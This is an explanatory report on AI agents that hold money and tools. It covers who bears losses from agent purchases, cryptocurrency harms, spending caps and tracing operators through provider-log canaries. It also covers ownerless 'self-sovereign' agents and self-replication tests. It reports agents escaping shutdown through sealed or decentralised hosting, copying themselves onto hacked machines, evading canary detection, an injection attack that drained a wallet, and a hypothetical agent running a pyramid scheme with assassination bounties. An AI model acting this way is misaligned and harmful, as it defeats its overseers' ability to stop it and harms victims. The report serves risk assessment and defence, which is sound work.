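Card disputes were built mainly for stolen cards, missing parcels and faulty goods. Agents add a harder case. Wagman imagines an agent with a 5,000-dollar budget for a family holiday. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every company delivered what the agent ordered.

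The loss from an agent's purchase could fall on the user who gave a vague instruction, the company whose model misread it, the airline whose agent negotiated worse terms for the user, the platform that ranked the hotels or the firm that processed the payment. Wagman argues that no rule determines which of them bears it. ENSafrica reads OpenAI's wallet terms as distinguishing the company's role from that of a bank, card issuer, payment network, lender or merchant.

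Under section 20 of South Africa's Electronic Communications and Transactions Act of 2002, a person who uses an electronic agent to make an agreement is presumed, with some qualifications, to be bound by it, even if that person did not review the terms. Section 25 attributes an automated message to the person on whose behalf the system was programmed, unless it is proved that the system did not properly execute its programming.

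That exception made sense for a program with fixed rules, but it is hard to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote a rule about beaches for the model to break. ENSafrica also cautions that a valid agreement does not settle who had authority to start the payment or who should bear the loss. In practice, the user has already paid and must persuade someone to refund the money.

Wagman would allocate the loss in advance, for example to the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when chips replaced magnetic stripes. Whichever party had not adopted chips bore certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave banks and shops a strong reason to upgrade.

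It is sensible to assign a loss to whoever could most easily have prevented it, but when an agent books a bad holiday, that party will vary. The user could have mentioned wanting a beach, or the agent's developer could have made it ask before any non-refundable booking. Losses from counterfeit card fraud were easier to assign because anyone could check whether a shop had a chip reader.

The platform may also have a conflict of interest. OpenAI takes no cut of wallet purchases at launch, but Wagman notes that a platform that later earned money from sellers would have a reason to favour some of them, and the user could not see it. A spending limit would not stop an agent from always picking the sponsored hotel priced just within the budget.

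In 2025, Anthropic and the AI testing company Andon Labs tested an agent's commercial judgement by having a Claude model run a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. In the experiment, called Project Vend, the model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, handed out discounts to customers who asked, and for a time told people to pay into an account that did not exist.

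A second phase later that year used newer models and better tools for tracking costs, and the shop had far fewer loss-making weeks. Customers could still talk the agent into bad deals. These were small trials with models that developers have since replaced, so they are weak evidence of how often today's agents would fail. They do show that, to a bank watching the account, the failures would have looked like a shop buying stock from a supplier.

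Results from agents that hold cryptocurrency are harder still to interpret. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) mentions Terminal of Truths, an agent whose wallet held a joke token called GOAT. Promotion raised the token's value to more than a million dollars. This gain likely reflects the agent's popularity online, so it is poor evidence that the agent could manage money.

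### What cryptocurrency adds

Marino and Juels argue that giving agents cryptocurrency creates harms that don't arise when agents use ordinary money. They are partly concerned about smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that can hold funds and pay them out automatically. They base their argument on four properties of blockchains.

Sovereignty means no bank or government can halt a transfer. Immutability means nobody can erase a transfer once the network has accepted it, and in most cases nobody can alter a smart contract. Pseudonymity means funds belong to an address, not to a named person. Trustless exchange means two strangers can do business because the contract pays automatically when its conditions are met.

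Marino and Juels derive three kinds of harm from these and use one example to illustrate them all. An operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

Marino and Juels call the first harm autonomy, meaning that outsiders cannot stop the activity, not that the agent works without asking for permission. This harm comes from sovereignty and immutability. Even after investigators identify the scheme, they may be unable to remove the contract or return the money, and the contract can keep attracting victims after the agent has stopped running.

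Because the contract's address is pseudonymous, the agent behind it can stay anonymous. Victims can see the address but may be unable to connect it to an agent, let alone to the person who runs the agent. Investigators may not know that software is responsible, which makes it hard to count the agents running such schemes.

Automaticity follows from trustless exchange. An agent can offer a reward through a contract, and a stranger can do the work without trusting the agent or knowing that it is an AI. In the example, the agent uses its profits to bet on the deaths of politicians and then offers a bounty for killing them. In a more ordinary case, it might rent computing power from a seller who does not know who the customer is.

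Marino and Juels accept that some features of cryptocurrency systems make the harms milder, and they base several of their proposed defences on these features. Most people eventually want to exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money or goods, and the exchanges where they do so often check identities. Issuers of some stablecoins can freeze funds. A public ledger can help investigators trace a payment, and developers can build an emergency stop into a smart contract. The Ethereum network has rolled back its ledger at least once.

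Marino and Juels also accept that fears about AI errors and misaligned goals may be exaggerated. Critics could object that these are familiar blockchain crimes, now committed by AI agents. They reply that agents can operate at great scale, make mistakes and pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them, and that this combination is new.

The critics seem to be right that the crime isn't new, since people have run pyramid schemes on blockchains for years. But novelty doesn't matter much to an assessor, because a familiar crime would still be a serious problem if agents could run a thousand copies of it at once with no human effort. The paper doesn't estimate how likely this is, and its central example is hypothetical.

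*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey that Juels edited with Giulia Fanti, is more cautious. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) list unstoppable agents and rogue smart contracts among the possible dangers, but say that which threats are realistic is still an open research question. They conclude that AI and cryptocurrency are still in the very early stages of meaningful integration.

Cryptocurrency payments may suit agents because fees are low and a wallet, unlike a bank account, does not need a human owner. But Allen and colleagues say that supporters have mostly shown that such payments are feasible, and still need to show with numbers that they work better than centralised alternatives. A company that could use a card should therefore ask what it would gain from a wallet before giving up refunds.

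A wallet automates payment, so software can sign a transfer at any hour, but it does not by itself make an agent independent. Somebody still chose the model, wrote its instructions and pays for its computer. An operator who keeps a copy of the key can empty the wallet, and one who controls the server can switch the agent off. Marino and Juels's worst cases also require an agent that can find its own funds and hosting, or an operator who does not want to stop it.

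An agent may be able to use cryptocurrency even if nobody gave it a wallet or payment tool. Marino and Juels point out that it could learn to use public software libraries for blockchains. Deployment B, the coding agent, has a command line and could create a wallet with a short script. The wallet would be empty, but a budget of zero in the configuration does not prove that the agent can never receive or send money.

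### An error and a theft

Marino and Juels report two losses from wallets that agents controlled. They cite published accounts of both and do not reconstruct the transfers from the ledger, so the amounts are approximate.

In the first case, Lobstar Wilde, an agent running on the OpenClaw software, meant to tip someone $100 worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, but sent tokens worth about $450,000 by mistake. Marino and Juels add that the transfer pushed up the price of SOL by 32%, which is hard to believe because SOL is one of the largest cryptocurrencies and a transfer of that size should barely move its price. The rise may have been in the price of a much smaller token. If so, $450,000 may also overstate the loss, because the recipient of a large holding in a small token can rarely sell it all at the quoted price.

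In the other case, an attacker got AIxbt, a popular agent with its own wallet, to send about $100,000 worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Marino and Juels describe this as a command injection attack, which could mean that the attacker fooled the model with text or broke into the software that controls it. The two need different remedies, because making a model resist hidden instructions doesn't stop an attacker who can issue commands directly.

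A limit on transfers could have contained both losses if neither the model nor the attacker could change it. Marino and Juels suggest limits on an agent's funding and spending, and wallets that need several signatures, one of them from a person. A limit of 100 SOL would not stop a transfer of another token, so the limit has to cover everything in the wallet at its current value.

A small starting balance also gives limited protection, because an agent's holdings can grow far beyond their original value, as those of Terminal of Truths did. An operator who puts 200 dollars in a wallet may later have much more to lose, and should check the balance and move any surplus somewhere the agent cannot reach.

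### Caps by amount, payee, rate and time

A cap on each payment is the most obvious limit but, on its own, one of the weakest. Suppose the operator of deployment C, the purchasing agent, replaces the card's 500-dollar monthly limit with a rule that no single payment may exceed 50 dollars. The agent could then spend more than 500 dollars a month by making eleven or more payments, even though the new rule sounds stricter.

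One evening C orders printer paper for 48 dollars. The shop takes the payment, but its confirmation page fails to load. The error message is added to the model's input, and the model responds by ordering again. C tries once a minute for eight hours. By morning it has placed 480 orders and spent 23,040 dollars, and every payment complied with the rule.

With the original monthly limit, the bank would have approved ten orders, totaling 480 dollars, and refused the eleventh, leaving the office with too much paper but no financial problem.

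More generally, if p is the largest payment allowed, r the number of payments per hour and T the hours until someone stops the agent, the loss can reach

p × r × T.

An agent that pays p per request, at r requests a second for T seconds, spends p × r × T. A cumulative cap of M keeps the total from exceeding M. Without the cap, the operator is relying on r and T to stay small, and an agent can make r very large. An x402 payment may be only one cent, but at 20 requests a second, a ten-hour loop would still cost $7,200.

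Attackers can get around a per-payment cap by splitting a large charge into small ones. A dishonest seller who wants 2,000 dollars from C can send forty bills for 50 dollars each.

Cumulative caps have loopholes too. If the limit resets on the first of the month, C can spend 500 dollars just before midnight and another 500 just after. A rolling limit, which counts the previous 30 days, prevents this. Caps also have to cover the whole organisation, because ten agents with 500-dollar cards can spend 5,000 dollars on the same fake supplier without any single card looking unusual.

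The other caps make up for what a limit on the total misses:

| Cap | What it would do for C | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Payee: two named suppliers | Blocks payment to an unknown seller | The agent buys the wrong goods, or sends them to an attacker's address |
| Rate: four payments a day | Holds the paper orders to 192 dollars on the first day | One large bad purchase goes through |
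| Time: office hours only | Ensures that someone is around to notice | The agent misses an urgent order at night |
| Expiry: card ends after the project | Stops a forgotten agent from spending | Nothing changes before the expiry date |

A list of approved payees is particularly useful against theft, because the attacker needs to send the money to someone who isn't on it. It is weaker when an approved payee is a marketplace with thousands of sellers or a shop that sells gift cards.

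If a tight cap stops C from replacing a broken 600-dollar monitor, someone will raise the limit to 1,000 dollars and probably never lower it again. It is better to let C make small routine purchases alone and refer anything larger or unusual to a person. Wagman's example of a useful condition is "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", which catches an expensive kind of mistake that a spending limit would miss.

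Where the cap is enforced matters as much as its size. A written instruction or a check in the scaffolding can fail if the agent can get the payment credentials through a command line. The bank's limit on C's card would still apply. For a self-custody wallet, the nearest equivalent is a smart contract that enforces the limit, or a second signing key that the agent cannot access.

Even a cap at the bank limits only what leaves the account. C might accept an annual subscription at 90 dollars a month, or order chairs for 3,000 dollars on an invoice payable in 30 days. Little or nothing would be charged to the card at first, but under a rule like South Africa's, both agreements could bind the operator. C's operator should block purchases on credit and recurring charges unless a person approves them, and tell regular suppliers that the agent cannot accept either.

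## Anonymity: establishing who answers for an agent

A rule that an agent's contracts bind its operator is of little use to a supplier who cannot find the operator. A victim seeking compensation has the same problem, as does a bank trying to warn someone about a runaway agent. Once the assessor has recorded an agent's tools and spending authority, the next step is to establish who would answer for it.

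### What "anonymous" can mean

People call an agent anonymous without saying what they don't know about it. An assessor can ask four separate questions: is this an agent, which agent is it, who operates it, and who can stop it?

Answering one of these questions often leaves the others open. The bank behind deployment C knows who holds the card but may not know that software placed the order. A forum may label an account as a bot and keep years of its posts without knowing who runs it. A cloud host can switch off a machine rented under a false name, while an operator who has lost the keys to an agent's wallet may be unable to stop its spending.

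Telling agents apart is harder than telling people apart. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imagined household in 2030 that lets an agent speed up its internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI visits because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent named in the log beside one of the decisions.

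During an incident, a company most urgently needs to know who can stop the agent, and that person should be available. If only one engineer can revoke B's credentials and that engineer is on holiday, the company cannot stop B even though it knows who operates it.

### Degrees of traceability

Operators can be traceable to different degrees, and an investigator loses something at each step down:

| Operator | What an outsider can find | What the investigator loses |
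|---|---|---|
| Verified | A name and address that someone has checked | Little, though the operator may be unable to pay |
| Known only to a provider | A bank, host or other company that holds the name | Time, and perhaps the whole case if the provider is abroad or refuses to help |
| Known only by a pseudonym | A stable label that links the agent's actions | Anyone to question, warn or sue |
| Unknown or absent | Separate actions with nothing to link them, or a label with nobody behind it | Possibly everything except the traces of the actions themselves |

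An investigator who cannot identify the operator also lacks the agent's instructions and logs, which could show whether the operator ordered the harm, made a careless mistake or fell victim to a prompt injection.

How anonymous an agent is depends on who is asking. An employer knows which employee uses deployment A, but the operator of a website that A reads may see only a request from a cloud company's network. The assessor should therefore rate traceability from the position of the people the agent might harm.

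| Deployment | Can outsiders tell it is an agent? | Which agent is it? | Who operates it? | Who can stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: research assistant | Sometimes, from its traffic | The user's session log shows this | A named user | The user |
| B: coding agent | Only if the company labels its work | Its account shows this, if it has its own | A known company | Staff who can revoke its credentials |
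| C: purchasing agent | The shop may not know | Its card shows this, if nobody else uses the card | A registered operator, whom the bank has also checked | The operator, or the bank by blocking the card |
| D: trading agent | They may guess from its trading pattern | Its wallet address shows this, while it keeps the same one | Known only by a pseudonym | Its operator, if there still is one, or its host, if someone can find it |

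The table shows some easy improvements. The company should give B a separate account, because if B works through an engineer's account, nobody can tell from the log whether the engineer or the agent deleted the database. C should have its own card for the same reason.

If D sends money to an exchange that checks its customers, D's operator may become known to a provider. Until then, nobody can tell from the ledger whether the operator is hiding, inactive or dead.

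### Tracing an agent through its model provider

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) define agent attribution as using an observed interaction with an agent to identify the operator responsible for deploying it. They don't regard agents as inherently more anonymous than people. They think ordinary investigations can solve individual cases but are too slow for the number of incidents that agents could cause.

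Much of the delay arises because the victim and the model provider each hold evidence the other lacks. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected an attack on its systems and began to reconstruct what the attacker had done. OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in an evaluation of its own agents. According to Chocron and colleagues, the attack was attributed only when the two investigations connected, because the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI as the company to contact.

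Their method joins the two halves with a canary, a distinctive piece of content that an investigator places where the agent will read it. Imagine an agent that floods a shop with false refund claims:

1. The shop reports the claims to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. A reply to the agent then includes an invented reference code.
2. The agent's scaffolding sends the reply to its model. If a provider hosts the model, the code enters that provider's logs under the operator's account.
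3. The investigator gives the code and a narrow time window to each participating provider, which searches its own logs.
4. A provider that finds a match can warn the operator, suspend the account, preserve the evidence or answer a court order.

The method requires a hosted model because the provider's log connects the code to an account. An operator who runs an open model on private machines creates no such log. Chocron and colleagues argue that hosted models still cover many serious cases, since even malicious operators want the best models. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. This argument will weaken as open models improve.

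In the tests, a simple search recovered every reference code that the team placed in a conversation or in a server's response to a hacking agent. But a code is useless if the operator's software rewrites incoming text before the model receives it. Against hostile operators, the team therefore uses semantic canaries, which are ordinary properties of meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or conversational habits.

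Each property is common, so the investigator secretly picks k of them from a list of n. A classifier at the provider then looks for sessions that contain at least m of the k. The conversation tests used a list of 30 properties, from which five can be picked in 142,506 ways. An operator who doesn't know which five were picked would have to suppress n − m + 1 properties to be certain of avoiding a match. When m is three, that is 28 of the 30, which would remove much of what the agent needs to hold a conversation.

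The results with five planted properties were:

| Setting | Found with no evasion | Found after general paraphrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Detection is weakest in conversations, because a short message carries each property in only one or two places. Planting nine properties raised detection to 84.7% under targeted rewriting. The rewriting also removed about a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, so evading detection made the agent worse at its job.

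If 10,000 conversations are active during the search window, a false-match rate of 1.5% produces 150 innocent matches alongside the guilty one. A stricter setting, with nine planted properties and a threshold of six, would cut that to about 20, but it finds only 79% of marked conversations even when no one tries to evade it. Chocron and colleagues therefore have the provider produce a ranked list of candidates for people to review. A provider that automatically suspended every matched account would mostly punish innocent users.

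The tests also differed from a real investigation. A language model wrote the conversations, and the hacking agent faced fifteen purpose-built challenges. The team did not search a commercial provider's logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

The investigator must also get the agent to read the canary. That is easy if the agent answers messages and much harder for D, because the investigator would have to guess what D reads. Even a correct match identifies only an account, which may be stolen or belong to a company that resells model access to thousands of customers.

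### Putting an owner on record

Attribution starts after the harm. The law could instead require someone to be on record before an agent acts.

Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identity" for the problem of tying every AI action to a responsible human. They distinguish it from "thick identity", which means sorting AI systems into stable units with coherent goals so that the law can penalise the agent itself. An assessor mainly needs thin identity. Thin identity is hard to establish partly because everyone who uses an agent risks liability, so even careful users have a reason to want its actions to be hard to trace.

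The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would carry a digital signature, which a bank or shop could check against a public registry that also records the owner. The AI system in charge could give its helpers narrower permissions, such as permission to spend up to 100 dollars.

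In the household example, investigators would trace the signature on the unauthorised connection to an A-corp and then to its owner. They would not need to decide whether seventeen copies count as one agent or seventeen. The owner would normally lose no more than the money invested in the A-corp, but courts could demand more if, say, the owner had used the company to hide a fraud.

Arbel and colleagues want the law eventually to require registration for agents that act in public. They expect many honest businesses to prefer dealing with registered agents, but they don't think voluntary registration will be enough. Some people harmed by an agent never chose to deal with it, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car. Dishonest agents may present false credentials, and some customers, such as money launderers, would rather not know who they are dealing with.

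Such a law would help most with deployments like B and C, whose operators are already easy to find. D's operator could ignore it. The law might still affect D if sellers and cloud hosts refused to serve unregistered agents, so the registry's value would depend heavily on who checks it.

A signature proves only that someone used the A-corp's key, and a thief could have done so. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that even a correctly identified owner may be abroad, dead or unable to pay.

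### Good reasons to stay anonymous

A public register of operators would also expose people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who asks an agent about bankruptcy or an embarrassing illness has no reason to give their name to every website it visits. The exposure is worse than in ordinary browsing because an agent may visit hundreds of sites in an afternoon. If it carried the same identifier everywhere, those sites could combine their records into a detailed history of its user's private concerns.

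Some people need protection from retaliation. A nurse might use an agent to compare a hospital's publicly available safety records before reporting the hospital to a regulator. If the hospital could look up who ran the agent, it could punish the nurse before the report was finished.

Businesses have their own reasons for secrecy. In the 1960s, Walt Disney's company bought land for its Florida resort through companies with unfamiliar names, because sellers would have raised their prices if they had known Disney was buying. An AI purchasing agent that named its operator to every supplier could reveal the operator's plans for a new product.

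In most of these cases, the operator needs to hide their name from the other party or the public, but could accept a bank or host knowing it and disclosing it under a court order. The main exception is a person who fears the government, which may be able to order the bank or host to reveal the name.

The claim to anonymity is strongest for agents like A, which only read and can do little direct damage. It is weaker for an agent that moves money or changes other people's systems, because strangers are left with the damage if nobody answers for it. The canary method fits this distinction fairly well, because ordinary operators do not have to register or continuously identify themselves, and providers search their logs only after a report of harm. However, users must trust those providers with the logs.

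### Proving that someone exists without naming them

Anonymous credentials offer a partial compromise. A bank or government office checks a person's documents and signs a digital credential, which the person keeps. When the person's agent visits a shop, the agent uses the credential to produce a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that lets the shop confirm that a valid credential exists without seeing the credential or the name on it.

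Some designs also give the person a different stable pseudonym at each site. A shop can then ban a customer whose agent misbehaves, and the customer cannot return under a new name with the same credential. Two shops that compare records still cannot tell that they share a customer.

The proof shows only that an issuer once checked a real person, not that this person runs the agent now, knows what it is doing or could pay for any damage. The holder may have lent or sold the credential, or a thief may have copied it.

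Proof that a person is behind an agent does not make that person accountable. If nobody can connect the proof to a name, a victim learns only that someone passed a check. Designers can deal with this by attaching an encrypted copy of the name, which a trustee may open under a court order. Only a provider then knows who the operator is, much as a bank knows its customers, and the shops hold no names that could leak.

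An assessor who encounters such a credential should therefore ask who can open it, on what grounds and for how long. If nobody can open it, the operator is pseudonymous at best.

### Agents with nobody left to find

Registration and credentials both assume that the agent still has an operator. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) describes three ways the link between them can disappear. An owner may lose track of an agent, much as people lose a pet that has no tag. An agent may create another agent with no information about its origin. An owner may also cut the link deliberately, perhaps to escape liability or tax.

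The tax motive could affect honest competitors too. If an agent that prepares tax returns has no identifiable owner and pays no tax on its income, it can charge less than a firm that pays its taxes. Customers who see no difference between the services would then favour the ownerless one.

Fagan looks for a solution in property law, starting with accession, which gives a thing to the owner of whatever it is closely connected to. A calf, for example, belongs to the owner of the cow. Under this rule, an untraceable agent on a firm's private server would belong to the firm, which can at least switch the server off.

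An agent on a large cloud service has a weaker connection to its host, because the host did not seek it out and may not control it. Fagan would instead apply first possession, the rule that gives a wild animal to whoever captures it. The first party to gain decrypted access to the agent and take custody of it would own it. If capture cost more than the agent was worth, a government or charity could pay a bounty. Declaring the government the owner wouldn't help, since the government would still have to capture the agent and would have no competitors pushing it to act quickly.

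These rules would give the agent a future owner, but they offer little to people it has already harmed. If the captor also inherited the agent's debts, few people would want to capture it. Fagan notes that existing law and cloud contracts prohibit breaking into accounts, so both would have to change. A careless change could reward people for breaking into systems whose owners were merely slow to answer.

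*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests that courts could treat an ownerless agent much as maritime law treats a ship. A court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim, even if the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Similarly, a court could seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software. The agent would have to be addressable, meaning that it has a stable identity through which others can contact and sanction it.

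This would help victims because they could make a claim without finding the operator. But a court with legal control of D would still lack the key to its wallet, so it couldn't hold D the way a port can physically hold a ship. The idea is most practical when an exchange holds the agent's funds or a cooperative host runs its software.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) is about agents that outlive the people who launched them. The paper is speculative design built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035. It is not a legal proposal or evidence that such agents will become common, but it describes the practical problem clearly. A blockchain cannot detect that a wallet's owner has died, so an agent can keep trading after the owner's death. The agent stops if it runs out of money, but anyone can revive it years later by adding funds.

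The fictional standard requires every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. After proof of the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir does not claim it, a community of verified people elects a new steward. If that vote fails, the agent passes to a jointly governed pool.

Hu and Fangting then look for ways to exploit their own rules. Someone could steal an agent by having its living owner declared dead, or kill the owner to speed up the inheritance. Stronger identity checks make theft and error less likely but make a false identity more valuable. In the final round, an agent has a named heir, perfect paperwork and a verified owner who does not exist.

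A company can face a more ordinary version of the same problem when the employee who set up an agent leaves. C's operator should name a second person who can cancel the card and shut the agent down, and set expiry dates on the agent's credentials and hosting as well as its card.

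## When an agent has tools, money and no known operator

If the operator of deployment D, the anonymous trading agent, died next week, D would keep running with nobody around to switch it off. Payments from its wallet would continue to cover its rented computers, and if its trades made enough money, they would fund the following months too.

An agent needs tools, money and anonymity together to keep itself running with nobody accountable for it. Without money, an anonymous agent stops when its prepaid hosting ends. If it has money but its operator is known, someone receives the complaints and can cancel the server. A wallet does nothing without an agent to use it. With all three, the agent uses its tools to earn money and pays for its own hosting, and a victim or a court can't identify anyone to order to stop it.

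### What a self-sovereign agent would be

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls such a system a self-sovereign agent and defines it by four properties. It works without real-time human oversight, and it obtains and manages enough resources to run without a fixed human sponsor. It can move or copy itself, so that no single party can easily shut it down, and it can adapt when its environment changes.

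The paper assumes that a developer sets a "sovereign" agent's overall goal, such as steady revenue, and that the agent changes only how it pursues that goal.

Qu and colleagues describe four levels on the way there:

| Level | What is new | What would stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Tool-assisted | Carries out long tasks with accounts, computing and money from a sponsor | Ending the process or revoking its credentials |
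| 2: Self-funding | Controls funds and earns enough to cover its costs | Shutting down its host or account, whatever its balance |
| 3: Replicating | Starts copies on other machines and passes on its keys, memory and policies | Removing copies faster than new ones start |
| 4: Fully self-sovereign | Tests and installs changes to its own code and methods | The same, but a countermeasure that works now may fail later |

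To reach level 2, D has to cover its costs as well as have a wallet. At level 3, the agent has to start copies faster than hosts remove them. If hosts remove two copies a week and the agent starts three, the number of copies grows by one a week. Each copy costs money, so the agent has to earn well above its own costs to keep this up.

According to Qu and colleagues, most of the components already exist. Software can control a wallet and rent a server, and some companies accept cryptocurrency for model access and computing. Agents still lack a dependable income. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, in which leading agents completed 2.5% of the work to an acceptable standard. That result dates from 2025 and probably understates what current agents can do. Qu and colleagues found no thorough benchmark that measures an agent's earnings and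 costs together, so nobody can say how much agents' ability to support themselves has improved.

The other gaps are reliability over long periods and safe self-modification. An agent that works from its own earlier outputs can build on an early mistake for weeks, and a change it makes to its own code can break something that used to work. Small risks add up when nobody is there to repair the damage. If an agent had a 1% chance each day of an error it could not recover from, it would have less than a 3% chance of lasting a year.

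Qu and colleagues nevertheless consider self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility. Their main evidence is that the components exist, which is weaker evidence than a complete, working agent would be.

### What sealed and decentralised hosting change

On an ordinary rented server, either the operator or the host can switch an agent off.

Sealed hosting weakens the operator's control. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip that isolates a program so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. Hu and Fangting explain that an agent can generate its wallet keys inside this environment. Nobody, including the person who launched the agent, can then extract the keys or sign in its place.

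If D ran this way, its operator could no longer empty the wallet, and a host who received a complaint about D could not look inside the program to check the complaint. The host could still turn off the machine, because sealing protects a program's secrets but doesn't keep it running.

Decentralised hosting is meant to solve that problem. Many independent owners rent out their machines through a shared network, so if one drops the agent, another can host it. Anyone who wants to stop the agent then has to persuade a lot of people, perhaps in several countries. But Allen and colleagues warn that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised in name only. In such a project, a small team may still be able to cut off an agent.

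An operator can build a shutdown command or an expiry date into an agent, but only before sealing it, because sealing is meant to prevent anyone from changing the program afterwards.

Even on a sealed, decentralised network, D would depend on people. If it uses a hosted model, the provider can close its account. It could run an open model instead, but it would have to rent much more powerful machines. D could pay for them in stablecoins without using a bank, but the machines' owners have electricity bills, so somebody has to exchange the stablecoins for ordinary money.

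In their speculative paper, Hu and Fangting expect control to shift to these outside connections. Websites could delist an agent, stablecoin issuers could freeze its funds, and data services could refuse to supply it. They compare this to quarantine rather than culling. These measures would make it harder for D to trade but might not stop it.

### Could D pay its own way?

An agent breaks even, in Qu and colleagues' account, when its expected revenue over a period is at least equal to its costs:

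E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(hosting) + C(transactions) + C(retries).

The last term covers wasted work, such as model calls for a task that fails. Here is an invented monthly budget for D:

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Model calls | $600 |
| Market data and other tools | $100 |
| Hosting | $80 |
| Transaction fees | $120 |
| Failed and repeated attempts | $100 |
| Total | $1,000 |

Suppose D's wallet holds $20,000 and its trades return 2% a month before these costs. D earns $400 in the first month and loses $600 after costs. To break even, it would need $50,000 ($1,000 / 0.02). A 2% monthly return is optimistic, since it compounds to about 27% a year, which few professional investors can sustain. At 1% a month, D would need $100,000.

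However, D can fail to break even and still run for a long time. If the returns and costs stay the same, the balance after t months is

50,000 − 30,000 × 1.02^t,

which reaches zero during the 26th month. Even if D never made a profitable trade, $20,000 would last 20 months. Someone who shows that D is uneconomic has shown only that it will stop eventually, unless someone adds funds, and it could do a great deal of harm in two years.

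The same arithmetic suggests that D would gain little from copying itself. With $60,000, D would earn $1,200 a month and have $200 left after costs. A second copy would double the costs to $2,000, but the two copies would trade with the same $60,000 and still earn $1,200 in total. An agent that sells its work could gain more, because each copy can serve more customers if there is demand. Qu and colleagues' account of self-funded copying therefore fits an agent that sells its work better than one that trades.

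So far there is little demand from other machines. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 11.64 million payments over 30 days on Base, a blockchain network, through x402, the pay-per-request standard. The payments totalled $639,049 across 84,314 sellers, an average of $7.58 per seller, which is less than a tenth of D's invented hosting bill. The count covers only one network and one stablecoin, many of the sellers may not be agents, and a few may earn far more than the average. Still, an agent could hardly rely on this market to support itself.

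Crime could change the result. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent optimised for revenue may find that illegal work pays better, even if its developer never intended it. An agent that broke into other people's computers and ran on them would also have no hosting bill. Tests of whether models can copy themselves onto other machines are therefore relevant to an agent's finances as well as to whether it can be shut down.

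### What the self-replication tests found

*RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides autonomous replication into component skills and provides tests for them. The skills fall into four areas: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), obtaining computing power, installing a copy of the model on it and keeping that copy running. Tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

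The UK's AI Security Institute, which runs these tests, published its results in December 2025. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best at obtaining computing and money, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running.

The AI Security Institute tested each skill separately with simplified tasks in controlled environments, using simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. A model that cannot do the separate tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but a model that can do them all might still be unable to do them in sequence undetected. The institute judged the models of the time unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would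 not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or would try to without being told.

A newer test combines the steps. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a machine and install a working copy of a model on it. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts (6%). Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%).

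In these runs, Claude installed Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, rather than a copy of itself, because outside users have no access to Claude's weights. One of the smaller Qwen models did copy itself, in 16 of 48 attempts. The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, so GPT-5.4's rate of 33% covers only 36 of its 82 runs.

The target machines were deliberately weak, each with a single easy flaw and no defences. Jeff Watkins, a consultant quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, compares the experiment to ordinary intrusion techniques. He thinks it is unfeasible for the largest models to copy themselves because they need so much computing power. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would also attract attention.

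That objection is weaker for an agent that rents its model from a provider, because the agent needs to copy only its software, memory and keys. But every copy then depends on the provider, which can cut them all off if it recognises them.

None of this shows how often an agent would copy itself unprompted. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested more than 20 agents under realistic operating pressures and measured how often their copying became uncontrolled, and how severely. Two of the models succeeded every time they tried to replicate, yet they behaved very differently. The paper concludes that the success rate is "a poor proxy for actual risk".

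Agents have also caused real incidents since the institute's 2025 results. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses this year's attack on Hugging Face to distinguish kinds of incident. Sourbut, who helped write RepliBench, says AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and out of their own test environments. As of October 2026, full escape is still hypothetical.

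### The people behind "autonomous" agents

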